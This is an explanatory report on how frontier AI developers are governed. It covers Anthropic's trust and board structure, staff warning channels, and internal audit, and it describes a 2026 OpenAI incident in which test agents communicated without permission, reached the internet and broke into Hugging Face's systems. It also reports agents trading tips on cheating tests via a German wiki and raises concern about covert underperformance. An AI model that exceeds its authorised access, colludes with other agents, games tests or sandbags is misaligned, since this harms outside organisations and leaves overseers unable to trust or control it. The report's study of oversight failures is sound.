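Suppose a future chief executive, who is also one of the seven founders, tells the board that a model passed a safety test it had failed. The trustees find out and want a new chief executive, but they can't dismiss anyone in management themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the filing, notes that Anthropic explicitly denies the trustees authority over strategy or daily management. The trustees would have to persuade the four directors they elect, or replace any who refused.

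Those four could then outvote the other three. The founders could not use their 50.1% to prevent their colleague's dismissal, because it counts in shareholder votes, not board votes. But it would let them keep the dismissed executive on the board, since they choose who fills the other three seats.

The trust can win such a vote only if it has filled its own seats. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the trust's four seats was empty in early October, after a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, so for about five months the trust was entitled to a board majority but did not have one. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless the vote involved a conflict of interest. A chief executive facing dismissal would surely have had such a conflict, but the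 motion would still have failed without a fourth vote. The chief executive could, however, have decided a tied vote on whether to delay a model.

It is also uncertain how many votes the board would need to dismiss the chief executive. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported in June that certain decisions needed a supermajority of the board. If dismissal is one of them, four votes out of seven might not be enough.

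Judging by the public terms, the trust would probably win a board vote, but it is much less certain that the result would last. OpenAI's directors won their vote in 2023, then gave way when nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's remaining founders could make a similar threat, and they might also be able to change the trust.

### Who could change the trust?

Suppose the founders respond by trying to reduce the trust's seats from four to three. Their majority of the general shareholder vote is probably not enough alone. Before the company went public, according to loops, its charter allowed the trust's special share to become ordinary stock only if the trustees and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed.

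Anthropic also said in 2023 that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and described this as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. It did not say how large these majorities had to be. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had therefore not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In October 2026, loops found no such override in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

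The planned share sale appears to have changed who can overrule the trust. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School thought a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. Gioino described their paper before the founders had their special share. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders could overrule the trust if employees backed them, but not otherwise, and that public shareholders could not decide the matter themselves.

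Employees could decide this conflict in favor of either the founders or the trustees. OpenAI's staff had to threaten resignation because they had no formal vote, whereas Anthropic's employees could vote their Class E shares. They might side with the founders, because they work for them and many would lose money if a safety dispute damaged the company. But employees who had seen the failed test might refuse to punish the trustees for acting on it.

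If the trust lost its special share, the directors would still have to follow Anthropic's public benefit provisions, according to KSL. But they would not have to answer to anyone whose main job was to protect that benefit, which is the weakness Anthropic created the trust to correct.

By contrast, the founders' departure would make the trust considerably more powerful than it is today, if the trust survived it. Once the founders' special vote lapsed, the trust would still elect most of the board and would no longer face a founding group with a majority of the shareholder vote. The directors would also begin serving staggered three-year terms, so a hostile investor could not replace all the directors in the other seats at once. The trustees holding this power would be chosen by people the public never elected.

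### What the trustees see before a release

Anthropic's trustees have some rights to information. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance described a right to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business. According to loops, these actions include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. An ordinary release, in which customers use a model that stays on Anthropic's computers, does not obviously count as a transfer.

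Under Anthropic's 2025 safety framework, if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided to proceed with a model after a formal capability assessment, they first had to share the decision and the underlying report with the board and the trust. The trustees could therefore read the evidence, but the executives did not need their approval. Anthropic replaced that version of the framework in February 2026. Kahn reported in October that the trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks.

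Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, said the trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. This may mean only that the trustees, once warned, can ask their directors to vote against a proposal. A separate veto would make the trust much stronger, but public descriptions do not establish that it has one over releases.

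The trust is not publicly known to have delayed a model or changed a decision to release one, though its advice may well have influenced decisions in private. When Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic said that the trust works to hold the company to its mission, but gave no example of a disagreement. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with a commentary by the trust, which gives the trustees a regular place to report any disagreements. Unlike the chair of OpenAI's committee, Anthropic's trustees have not had to answer questions under oath.

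### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other four developers have no equivalent of Anthropic's trust. Their boards also oversee businesses much broader than frontier AI, including advertising, office software and rockets.

| Developer | Who can replace the directors | Board body responsible for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (owned by Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | Audit and Compliance Committee, as part of its general oversight of risk |
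| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | No dedicated body disclosed |
| Microsoft | Ordinary shareholders | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Elon Musk | None disclosed |

At Google DeepMind, the people who review AI safety most closely sit well below Alphabet's board. Two councils of company employees do this work. The Responsibility and Safety Council examines research and products, and the AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, works on the most extreme risks. A dispute they could not settle would go to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, then to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and then to the board. In 2024 Alphabet's board opposed a shareholder proposal to write AI oversight explicitly into the charter of its Audit and Compliance Committee, and the proposal failed.

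DeepMind's founders once wanted more independence than it has now. When Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed to create an ethics board, but it never published the members' names. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, partly because its leaders thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks. Pichai can therefore overrule Hassabis, as he can overrule the head of any other division.

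Page and Brin have a little over half of Alphabet's votes because their Class B shares carry ten votes each. Neither runs the company day to day, so they could in principle act as a check on Pichai. But nothing requires them to intervene on safety grounds, and they have a great deal of money at stake.

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive, and he holds about 61% of the votes with roughly an eighth of the stock. He could replace any director who tried to stop a release. Meta's audit and risk committee deals with major risks in general. The company's Oversight Board is an outside body that rules on content moderation and cannot block the release of an AI model.

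One legal limit on Zuckerberg's control could serve as a model. After Facebook's privacy scandals, a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the company to create an independent privacy committee. Only a supermajority of the board could dismiss its members, so Zuckerberg could not remove one simply because he disliked their decisions. Nobody has imposed a similar arrangement on Meta's frontier AI work. If New Mexico's allegation about AI companions is true, the staff whose proposals Zuckerberg rejected had no executive above him to appeal to.

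Microsoft is the closest of the four to a conventional public company. No shareholder controls it, and investors can vote on every director each year. The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees responsible AI, and an internal council led by senior executives coordinates the work. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, Satya Nadella, without a founder's permission. But investors could also vote out directors who delayed a profitable model, and the committee's wide remit leaves it limited time for any one launch.

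xAI has the least public structure. It began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but had given up that status by May 2024, CNBC reported the following year. SpaceX took it over in February 2026. Musk controls SpaceX and leads it as chief executive, so a director who objected to a Grok release would have to challenge the person who could replace her. The risk owners planned in xAI's safety framework could not overrule him either.

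### Protection from investors, and from correction

The case for concentrated control is clearest when safety is expensive. Suppose a developer could earn $3 billion by releasing a model this quarter, but its engineers want three more months to test it. Investors in an ordinary company might sell their shares or campaign for new directors. Founders with a majority of the votes can accept the delay without fearing for their jobs, and trustees who own no stock have no personal loss to weigh against it. In its filing, Anthropic warns Class A shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, which is an advantage in a case like this.

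Lichtenberg cited some evidence that founder control need not hurt investors either. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies with more than one class of stock had beaten comparable companies by about 19 percentage points in the three years after going public, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not have caused the difference, since founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand them. The comparison also measures only returns, and a company can earn high returns for its shareholders while taking excessive risks with other people's safety.

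Protection from investors helps safety only if the people it protects want to be careful. Founders may be as determined to win a race as any shareholder, and their votes make them hard to remove even when they are reckless. Outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta have repeatedly proposed giving every share an equal vote, and the founders have had enough votes to defeat the proposals. The same weakness appeared at xAI, which restricted Grok's image editor only after pressure from governments and the public.

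Fried and Reiter made a different argument against trustees, based on the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and state pension funds sold Unilever stock. The next year Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights, the result they had tried to prevent. Fried saw the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman.

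He thought Anthropic's design was better because investors could dismiss trustees who went too far, and the threat would encourage compromise. "The guardians have some power", he told Gioino, but "they can't go too far". Trustees who fear dismissal will avoid pointless fights, but they may also avoid the difficult fight over safety for which Anthropic created the trust. Since the share sale, the trustees seem to need to avoid offending the founders and employees, whose work the trust is supposed to check.

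Three examples are too few to say how such arrangements usually end, and Anthropic's arrangement has never faced an open conflict. Gioino noted that neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati gave outside guardians the power to override investors at the AI companies they founded after leaving OpenAI.

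## How staff warnings reach decision-makers

Directors, trustees and executives can act only on problems they hear about. The first people to see a model misbehave are usually researchers and engineers several levels below them, who may not realise how serious the misbehaviour is or know whom to tell.

### Routes for bad news

Suppose an engineer working on the imagined voice feature finds, a week before launch, that its filter fails far more often for teenagers than for adults. She would normally tell her manager. If the feature were already live and causing harm, she could file an incident report, which opens a record and calls in a response team. Escalation rules determine how serious a problem must be before more senior staff must be told. All of these routes depend on people who may want to launch on time, so companies also need channels that bypass them.

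| Route | When it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | The fault is ordinary and fixable | The manager may soften the warning or drop it |
| Incident report | Something is going wrong now | Staff must first recognise it as an incident |
| Anonymous line | The employee fears retaliation | Few people may have known the fact, so colleagues can guess who reported it |
| Board member or committee | Executives have ignored the warning | Part-time directors may not understand it |
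| Regulator | The company may have broken the law | Much risky conduct is legal |
| Press | Other routes have failed | The employee may breach confidentiality, and the harm has often happened |

Warnings get lost in long chains even when everyone in them is fairly conscientious. If four people must each pass a warning upwards and each does so 80% of the time, only about 41% of warnings reach the top. A second route of the same length would raise that to about 65% if the two routes failed independently, but they often fail together because a sign that nobody understands gets lost on every route. Extra routes also bring the board more false alarms, which take up time it needs for real warnings.

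### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise their staff

Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic let staff anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It promised to protect them from retaliation and to give them a way to take reports about the officer's own conduct to the board. The officer also had to update the board regularly on substantial breaches and overall trends. The board's involvement matters because the officer, Jared Kaplan, is a co-founder who helps build the models. But staff were guaranteed a route to a director only for complaints about him, and the channel covered only breaches of the policy. An employee who thought a decision complied with the policy but was reckless would have had to raise it some other way.

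OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, covers a wider range of complaints. Staff can go to a manager, the legal or human resources department, or an anonymous hotline, and the company prohibits retaliation. The Preparedness Framework directs employees to the same policy for concerns about a breach of the framework or how OpenAI is carrying it out. Neither company is known to publish how many safety reports it receives or what happens to them, so outsiders can't tell whether staff trust and use these channels. California has required large developers to run an anonymous channel since January 2026.

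OpenAI published its policy after a dispute over what departing staff could say. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked them to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause that would have allowed it. OpenAI then released former staff from the agreements, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them.

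A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Anthropic had used similar non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and promised later that year that such clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns. These changes removed a strong reason for former employees to stay silent, but did less for current employees, who still depended on the company for pay, promotion and unvested shares.

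### OpenAI's July 2026 security incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyberattack skills got into outside companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report the company published the same day.

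| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | One OpenAI team saw an agent communicating with others and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders opened a security incident after an internal service failed |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
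| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

OpenAI has not said whether the team that saw the signs in May reported them, or to whom. If the team reported them, someone failed to act on the report or pass it on. If not, the staff were probably unsure what counted as an incident. A new hotline would do little to fix that, because people don't use a hotline to report something they consider odd but harmless.

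The alert on 27 June got further. Responders traced the suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff then decided to let it continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Their mistake is understandable. The test was supposed to make agents attack software, so an attack could easily have looked like the test working as intended. To judge the decision fairly, we would also need to know how many similar alerts the same staff had rightly dismissed. An OpenAI employee quoted by Not For Private Gain said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which may have made this one seem routine.

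The people leading the response in early July had the best chance to stop the agents. They found that agents had taken control of an internal service, repaired it and blocked the known ways in. However, OpenAI said they had not realised that the agents had been communicating with one another, or why that mattered. They therefore fixed a security fault without addressing the behaviour that had exploited it, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. One team had seen models misbehaving and another had seen a damaged system, but apparently nobody connected the two in time.

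OpenAI's system for monitoring models' written reasoning did not run on these tests. The company estimated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had stopped the test, and the people who received an alert on 27 June did not stop it.

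OpenAI learned of its role a week after the break-in ended. In its summary, it admitted that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report said only that they "could have", a weaker admission because staff can miss an opportunity without making an error. Both documents made this judgement in hindsight. Not For Private Gain noted that Anthropic's and Meta's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, but considered OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious.

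### Who may stop a test now

OpenAI has changed how staff respond to severe alerts. In June, the on-call staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Under the 30-minute rule described earlier, responders can now let a test continue only if they have evidence that the alert is a false alarm. They can also end the test themselves. OpenAI is working on a way to shut tests down automatically if nobody answers an alert.

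The company also promised clearer rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. The power to approve a restart could matter as much as the power to stop, since the agents broke into Hugging Face only after OpenAI had stopped, repaired and restarted its tests. But in August OpenAI described much of the work on these rules as still in progress and did not name the roles that would hold these powers.

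The new rule may become harder to follow over time. Monitors raise false alarms, and researchers lose time and computing power with each pause. Staff who have paused ten harmless runs may clear the eleventh alert too quickly. OpenAI could check for this by recording how often responders clear alerts within the half hour and having someone outside the research teams review a sample.

### Limits on the outside investigators

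OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days and focused mostly on events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts and let them talk to staff. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that METR said the arrangement set "an excellent precedent".

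The investigators studied a period that began on the day testing resumed, so they largely left out the main failures of escalation: the sighting in May, the advice in June and the decision to restart. They also studied what the agents did, not how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings. As a result, the public account of those failures comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported further criticism of the investigation's terms. The investigation did not cover a separate break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups such as METR depend on the companies they investigate for future access, which gives them a reason to be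 gentle. But METR published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, and there is no sign that it suppressed any. Krueger's concern applies more to what investigators can ask for, since a group that wants to be invited back may accept a narrow remit more readily than a regulator would.

### An incident that staff took to the press

OpenAI knew about another incident that summer besides the Hugging Face attack. Its agents had spent about two months using a German programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests. Reuters first reported the incident in early September, and OpenAI confirmed it only afterwards. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet.

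OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, but according to Nolan, the employees had accused executives. The company said the episode resembled incidents it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting them. That is a reasonable defence for not announcing every strange test result. It is less convincing here because the agents had disrupted someone else's website, and its moderators had been deleting the agents' pages without knowing who was responsible.

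Two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the July attack whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. OpenAI did report the wiki incident to the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report. The public therefore learned of the incident from employees who spoke to Reuters rather than from OpenAI, although a regulator may already have known. OpenAI then said it would develop a framework for reporting such incidents.

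### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. OpenAI told CBS News that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

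The researchers gave their own accounts in posts on X and in the open letter by Korbak and colleagues.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the rules were still being written |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and never shared company secrets |
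| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the accident within minutes |

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons for firing the three employees. The company told her it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) added OpenAI's claim that each had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The wording suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint. In an internal memo OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

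No public evidence settles who is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, including details that could help someone steal a model or copy an attack. A company may also have good reasons not to discuss a dismissal in public. Korbak, however, said OpenAI put nothing in writing, which would make it hard for him to answer a specific charge. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, accepted that researchers should not be free to disclose technical secrets. But he said it was crucial to know what kind of information they had allegedly mishandled, as 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reported.

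The dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking even if OpenAI was justified. An employee who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal may avoid all conversations with outside evaluators, including permitted ones. Wang's case could discourage people from admitting mistakes because, if her account is complete, she reported her own error at once and lost her job anyway. In American civil aviation, by contrast, pilots can report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives the penalty if they do so within ten days.

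There are also reasons not to overstate the threat. That July, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for "pacing", Wang's term for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, and OpenAI is not known to have punished anyone for signing. Korbak and colleagues also feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. But NPR reported that OpenAI said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and its November announcement of embedded assessments included METR. Korbak and colleagues had also asked for written rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, and publishing those rules would be an easy way to show it.

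A similar dispute followed two dismissals in 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on safety. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He had also sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, and he believed this had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI said it had not. In both years, OpenAI and the people it dismissed disagreed about when consulting outside experts counts as leaking.

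### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, chose to leave in September 2026. The Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision, according to NPR, and his warnings about AI drew lawmakers' attention. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, he said that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

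The newsletter also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. This was his personal estimate, not the company's reply to Coxon, but it shows that staff can share much of a colleague's fear and still decide to stay. The attack that helped to prompt Coxon's departure happened at a rival, so his resignation is weak evidence about how well Anthropic handles warnings from its own staff.

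David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He wrote that the company's culture was broken and that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He said OpenAI worked by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that those failures were growing as its systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relayed these passages from TechCrunch.

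Robinson thought that better rules and new laws would not be enough. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where overlapping safeguards stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. The July incident fits his argument quite well, because one judgement by on-call staff was enough to let the test continue. But the comparison is limited because AI developers are still discovering how their models fail, while nuclear engineers already know a great deal about reactor failures. AI developers may have to learn some things by trial, but they can do so where a failure is less likely to affect anyone else.

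OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) noted that in the preceding weeks the company had cancelled a model over safety problems, stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about its agents' activity. These steps were expensive, and they count against the idea that nothing can interrupt the sprint. But they all followed the July attack, so they are also consistent with Robinson's complaint that OpenAI corrects course only after something has failed.

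### What a resignation is evidence of

A resignation shows that someone thought leaving was better than staying, and resigning publicly can harm the person who does it. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign in 2024 was strong evidence that he meant what he said, because he expected to lose a lot by refusing. But a sincere forecast can still be wrong. Coxon may have learned things about the abilities of Anthropic's models that outsiders did not know, but his access to the models could not show him how likely extinction is. Hubinger had similar access and drew a different conclusion about what to do.

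Money makes motives harder to judge. After Robinson's essay appeared, one sceptic proposed that everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. This is fair, because an employee who is already rich gives up less by leaving. But wealth is a poor reason to dismiss what such people say, because someone who no longer needs the salary can speak more freely than a colleague with a mortgage and unvested shares.

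Departures can also look like a pattern when they have different causes. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024), and many of the company's other safety staff left that year too. Kokotajlo suspected that many shared his worries, but told Fortune he could not speak to everyone's reasons. People also leave for better offers, after reorganisations or because they are tired. The number of departures is hard to interpret without comparing it with departures from other teams at the same company, or from safety teams elsewhere.

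What a departing employee reports is usually better evidence than the departure itself. In an example with invented figures, a careless company has a 90% chance each year of losing at least one safety researcher in public protest, and a careful company has a 60% chance, because people who work on AI risk tend to be worried about it. For an observer who initially thought a company equally likely to be careless or careful, one resignation would raise the probability that it was careless only to 60%. The researcher might also reveal that reviewers received the test results the night before a launch. If that happens at 40% of careless companies and 5% of careful ones, the claim alone, if true, would raise the probability from 50% to about 89%. A specific, checkable claim can therefore be worth more than several expressions of alarm.

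Robinson had worked on 12 launches when he wrote in his essay that their pace left too little room for care. OpenAI or its board could check this against dated records of when reviewers received each report, how long they had to read it and whether anyone asked for more time. The company could also ask the people who took over his work, although they have more to lose than he did by speaking frankly. His broader claim that the culture is broken would be much harder to test.

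## Risk officers, internal audit and outside scorecards

To check David Robinson's claim that OpenAI rushed its launches, someone who doesn't answer to the executives who set the launch dates would have to read the company's internal records and report to the board. Many large companies have internal auditors for this kind of work. Many also have a chief risk officer, who tracks what could go wrong across the whole business. The auditors also check the risk officer's work, so the two jobs need different people.

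### What a risk officer and an auditor would do

If the company behind the imagined voice feature appointed a risk officer, she would start by listing the serious harms its models could cause. She would rate each harm for likelihood and severity and record who is responsible for preventing it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample list with illustrative ratings. Theft of a model's weights by a foreign state scored 15, and unauthorised use of an unreleased model inside the company scored 8.

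The risk officer would then look for gaps between teams. The engineers who built the romance filter may assume that the age check catches most teenagers, while the age-check team assumes that the filter will protect anyone the check misses. Each team could honestly report that its own risk is acceptable even though the combined risk is too high. She would ask for a combined failure rate, argue with product leaders who wanted to accept it, and tell the board if she lost the argument.

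In corporate governance, "internal audit" means a permanent team that reports to the board, usually through its audit committee, though AI researchers sometimes use the term for any in-house test. Internal auditors would not build safeguards or approve launches. To choose their work, they trace how each major harm could happen and list the controls that should stop it. They then propose a plan, typically for a year, that focuses on the greatest risks, and the board approves it.

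### Auditing one release rule

Suppose the audit plan includes the company's rule that no model may launch until it has finished every test the safety framework requires. The auditors first set the scope, here the past year's 12 releases. They also have to define "finished", because the launch team may count a test that ran on an earlier version of the model when the auditors would not.

They then collect the list of required tests, the logs showing when each test ran and on which version, and the dated launch approvals, and they interview the people involved. They take the logs directly from the testing system where they can, because a spreadsheet prepared by the launch team could leave out a test the team forgot.

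Auditors check whether a control would work if everyone followed it, and whether people do follow it. Here they might find a design fault, such as launch software that lets a manager tick "tests complete" without attaching any results. To see what happened in practice, they compare the test dates with the launch approval dates. In an invented example, 12 releases needed ten tests each. Of those 120 tests, 111 finished on time, six finished after an executive had approved the launch, and three ran only on an earlier version of the model.

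Checking every record is worthwhile when failures are rare. Auditors who picked 20 of the 120 tests at random would have about an 18% chance of missing all nine failures.

The auditors' report to the board could be short:

| Part of the report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Finding | Nine of 120 required tests were late or covered the wrong version |
| Rating | High |
| Effect | Executives approved some launches without knowing the results |
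| Recommendation | Block approval in the launch software until it has a result for the final version |
| Management's response | Agrees, with an exception for urgent security fixes |
| Owner and deadline | Head of launch review, three months |

After the deadline, the auditors confirm that the new software exists and check the next few releases, since managers may have started to label ordinary launches as urgent security fixes. If the problem continues, the auditors go back to the board.

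This audit would not show that the tests were any good. A company could finish all ten tests on time and still have none for the capability that later causes harm. Judging the list of tests would take a separate and much harder audit.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

When Schuett argued for internal audit in 2023, no frontier AI developer appeared to have it. He thought auditors could catch weak safety tests. A company may never test for a particular capability, or may test it in conditions unlike real use. The people who run the tests often build the model too, so they have a reason to play down a bad result. Most tests measure only how a model behaves, which a deceptive model could fake. Auditors could compare the company's tests with those of its rivals, challenge optimistic readings of the results and, with enough technical skill, look for signs that a model had underperformed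 on purpose. OpenAI has admitted that it probably could not reliably catch Astra covertly underperforming, which suggests that even very good auditors would struggle to do so.

Auditors would also give directors information that had not passed through management. Schuett cited OpenAI's 2023 board crisis as a warning, but acknowledged that it was hard to say what an audit team would have changed. The team might have told the directors about ChatGPT before the launch, and it could have checked some of what Sam Altman told them, but it could hardly have restored their trust in him.

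Staff could also take their concerns to the internal auditors, though Schuett noted that auditors don't typically do this job. An engineer could show confidential evidence to someone outside management without sending it outside the company. This would suit employees who fear both their managers and being accused of leaking, and OpenAI may have more such employees since the dismissals of October 2026.

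He conceded that audits slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thought auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods and added weeks or months. He argued that such delays can benefit a company, and cited the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example isn't very convincing, because an audit of safety controls might not have looked for such mistakes.

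Senior managers can also capture an audit team that looks independent on the organisation chart. Even without forbidding an audit, they can answer requests slowly or hint that a cooperative auditor could later get a job in the product division. Schuett therefore wanted outside auditors and independent expert red-teamers as well.

Schuett's other concern was finding qualified people, since few candidates understand both auditing and frontier AI. He suggested hiring some auditors and some AI experts, then teaching each group the other's subject. A team without both skills could confirm that a test took place without noticing that it was the wrong test. Schuett believed that the benefits outweighed all these problems, but he also warned that a company's reputation may gain more from visibly having auditors than from anything they find.

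### The 2025 proposals

Gomez and colleagues described the practical choices a developer would face, beginning with what to audit. Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it (such as security, monitoring and incident response), or how executives and directors make decisions. Audits of a model give the most direct evidence of danger but are expensive and go out of date quickly. Audits of decision-making are cheap and last longer, but a company with excellent paperwork can still have failing controls. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for incidents but left known software flaws unpatched.

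OpenAI's July 2026 incident shows why the middle layer matters. The company had a system for monitoring models' reasoning, but it did not run on the tests in which agents attacked Hugging Face. An auditor without much knowledge of machine learning might have found that gap by comparing the list of running tests with the list of monitored ones, but could easily have missed it by reading only the policies and committee minutes.

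The company must also decide whether to use its own auditors or an outside firm. An in-house team knows the business and keeps sensitive material inside the company, but outsiders may not believe its findings. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to that material and may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favoured a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in specialists. They also wanted a cooling-off period for auditors who come from the safety teams, so that nobody audits controls they recently designed.

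OpenAI began admitting outside specialists as evaluators in November 2026, but it is not publicly known to have an audit chief who decides what they examine and reports the results to the board. In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An in-house team could help those auditors find the right records and, after the auditors leave, check that managers act on their findings.

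Most companies audit their riskiest areas about once a year, which is slow for an industry where major models come out roughly every 110 days, by the paper's figures. Gomez and colleagues thought annual audits could still suit decision-making structures, which change less often. They suggested rapid reviews of six to eight weeks for sudden problems, and continuous automatic checks for some technical controls. The release rule in the example would suit an automatic check, because software can compare two dates before every launch.

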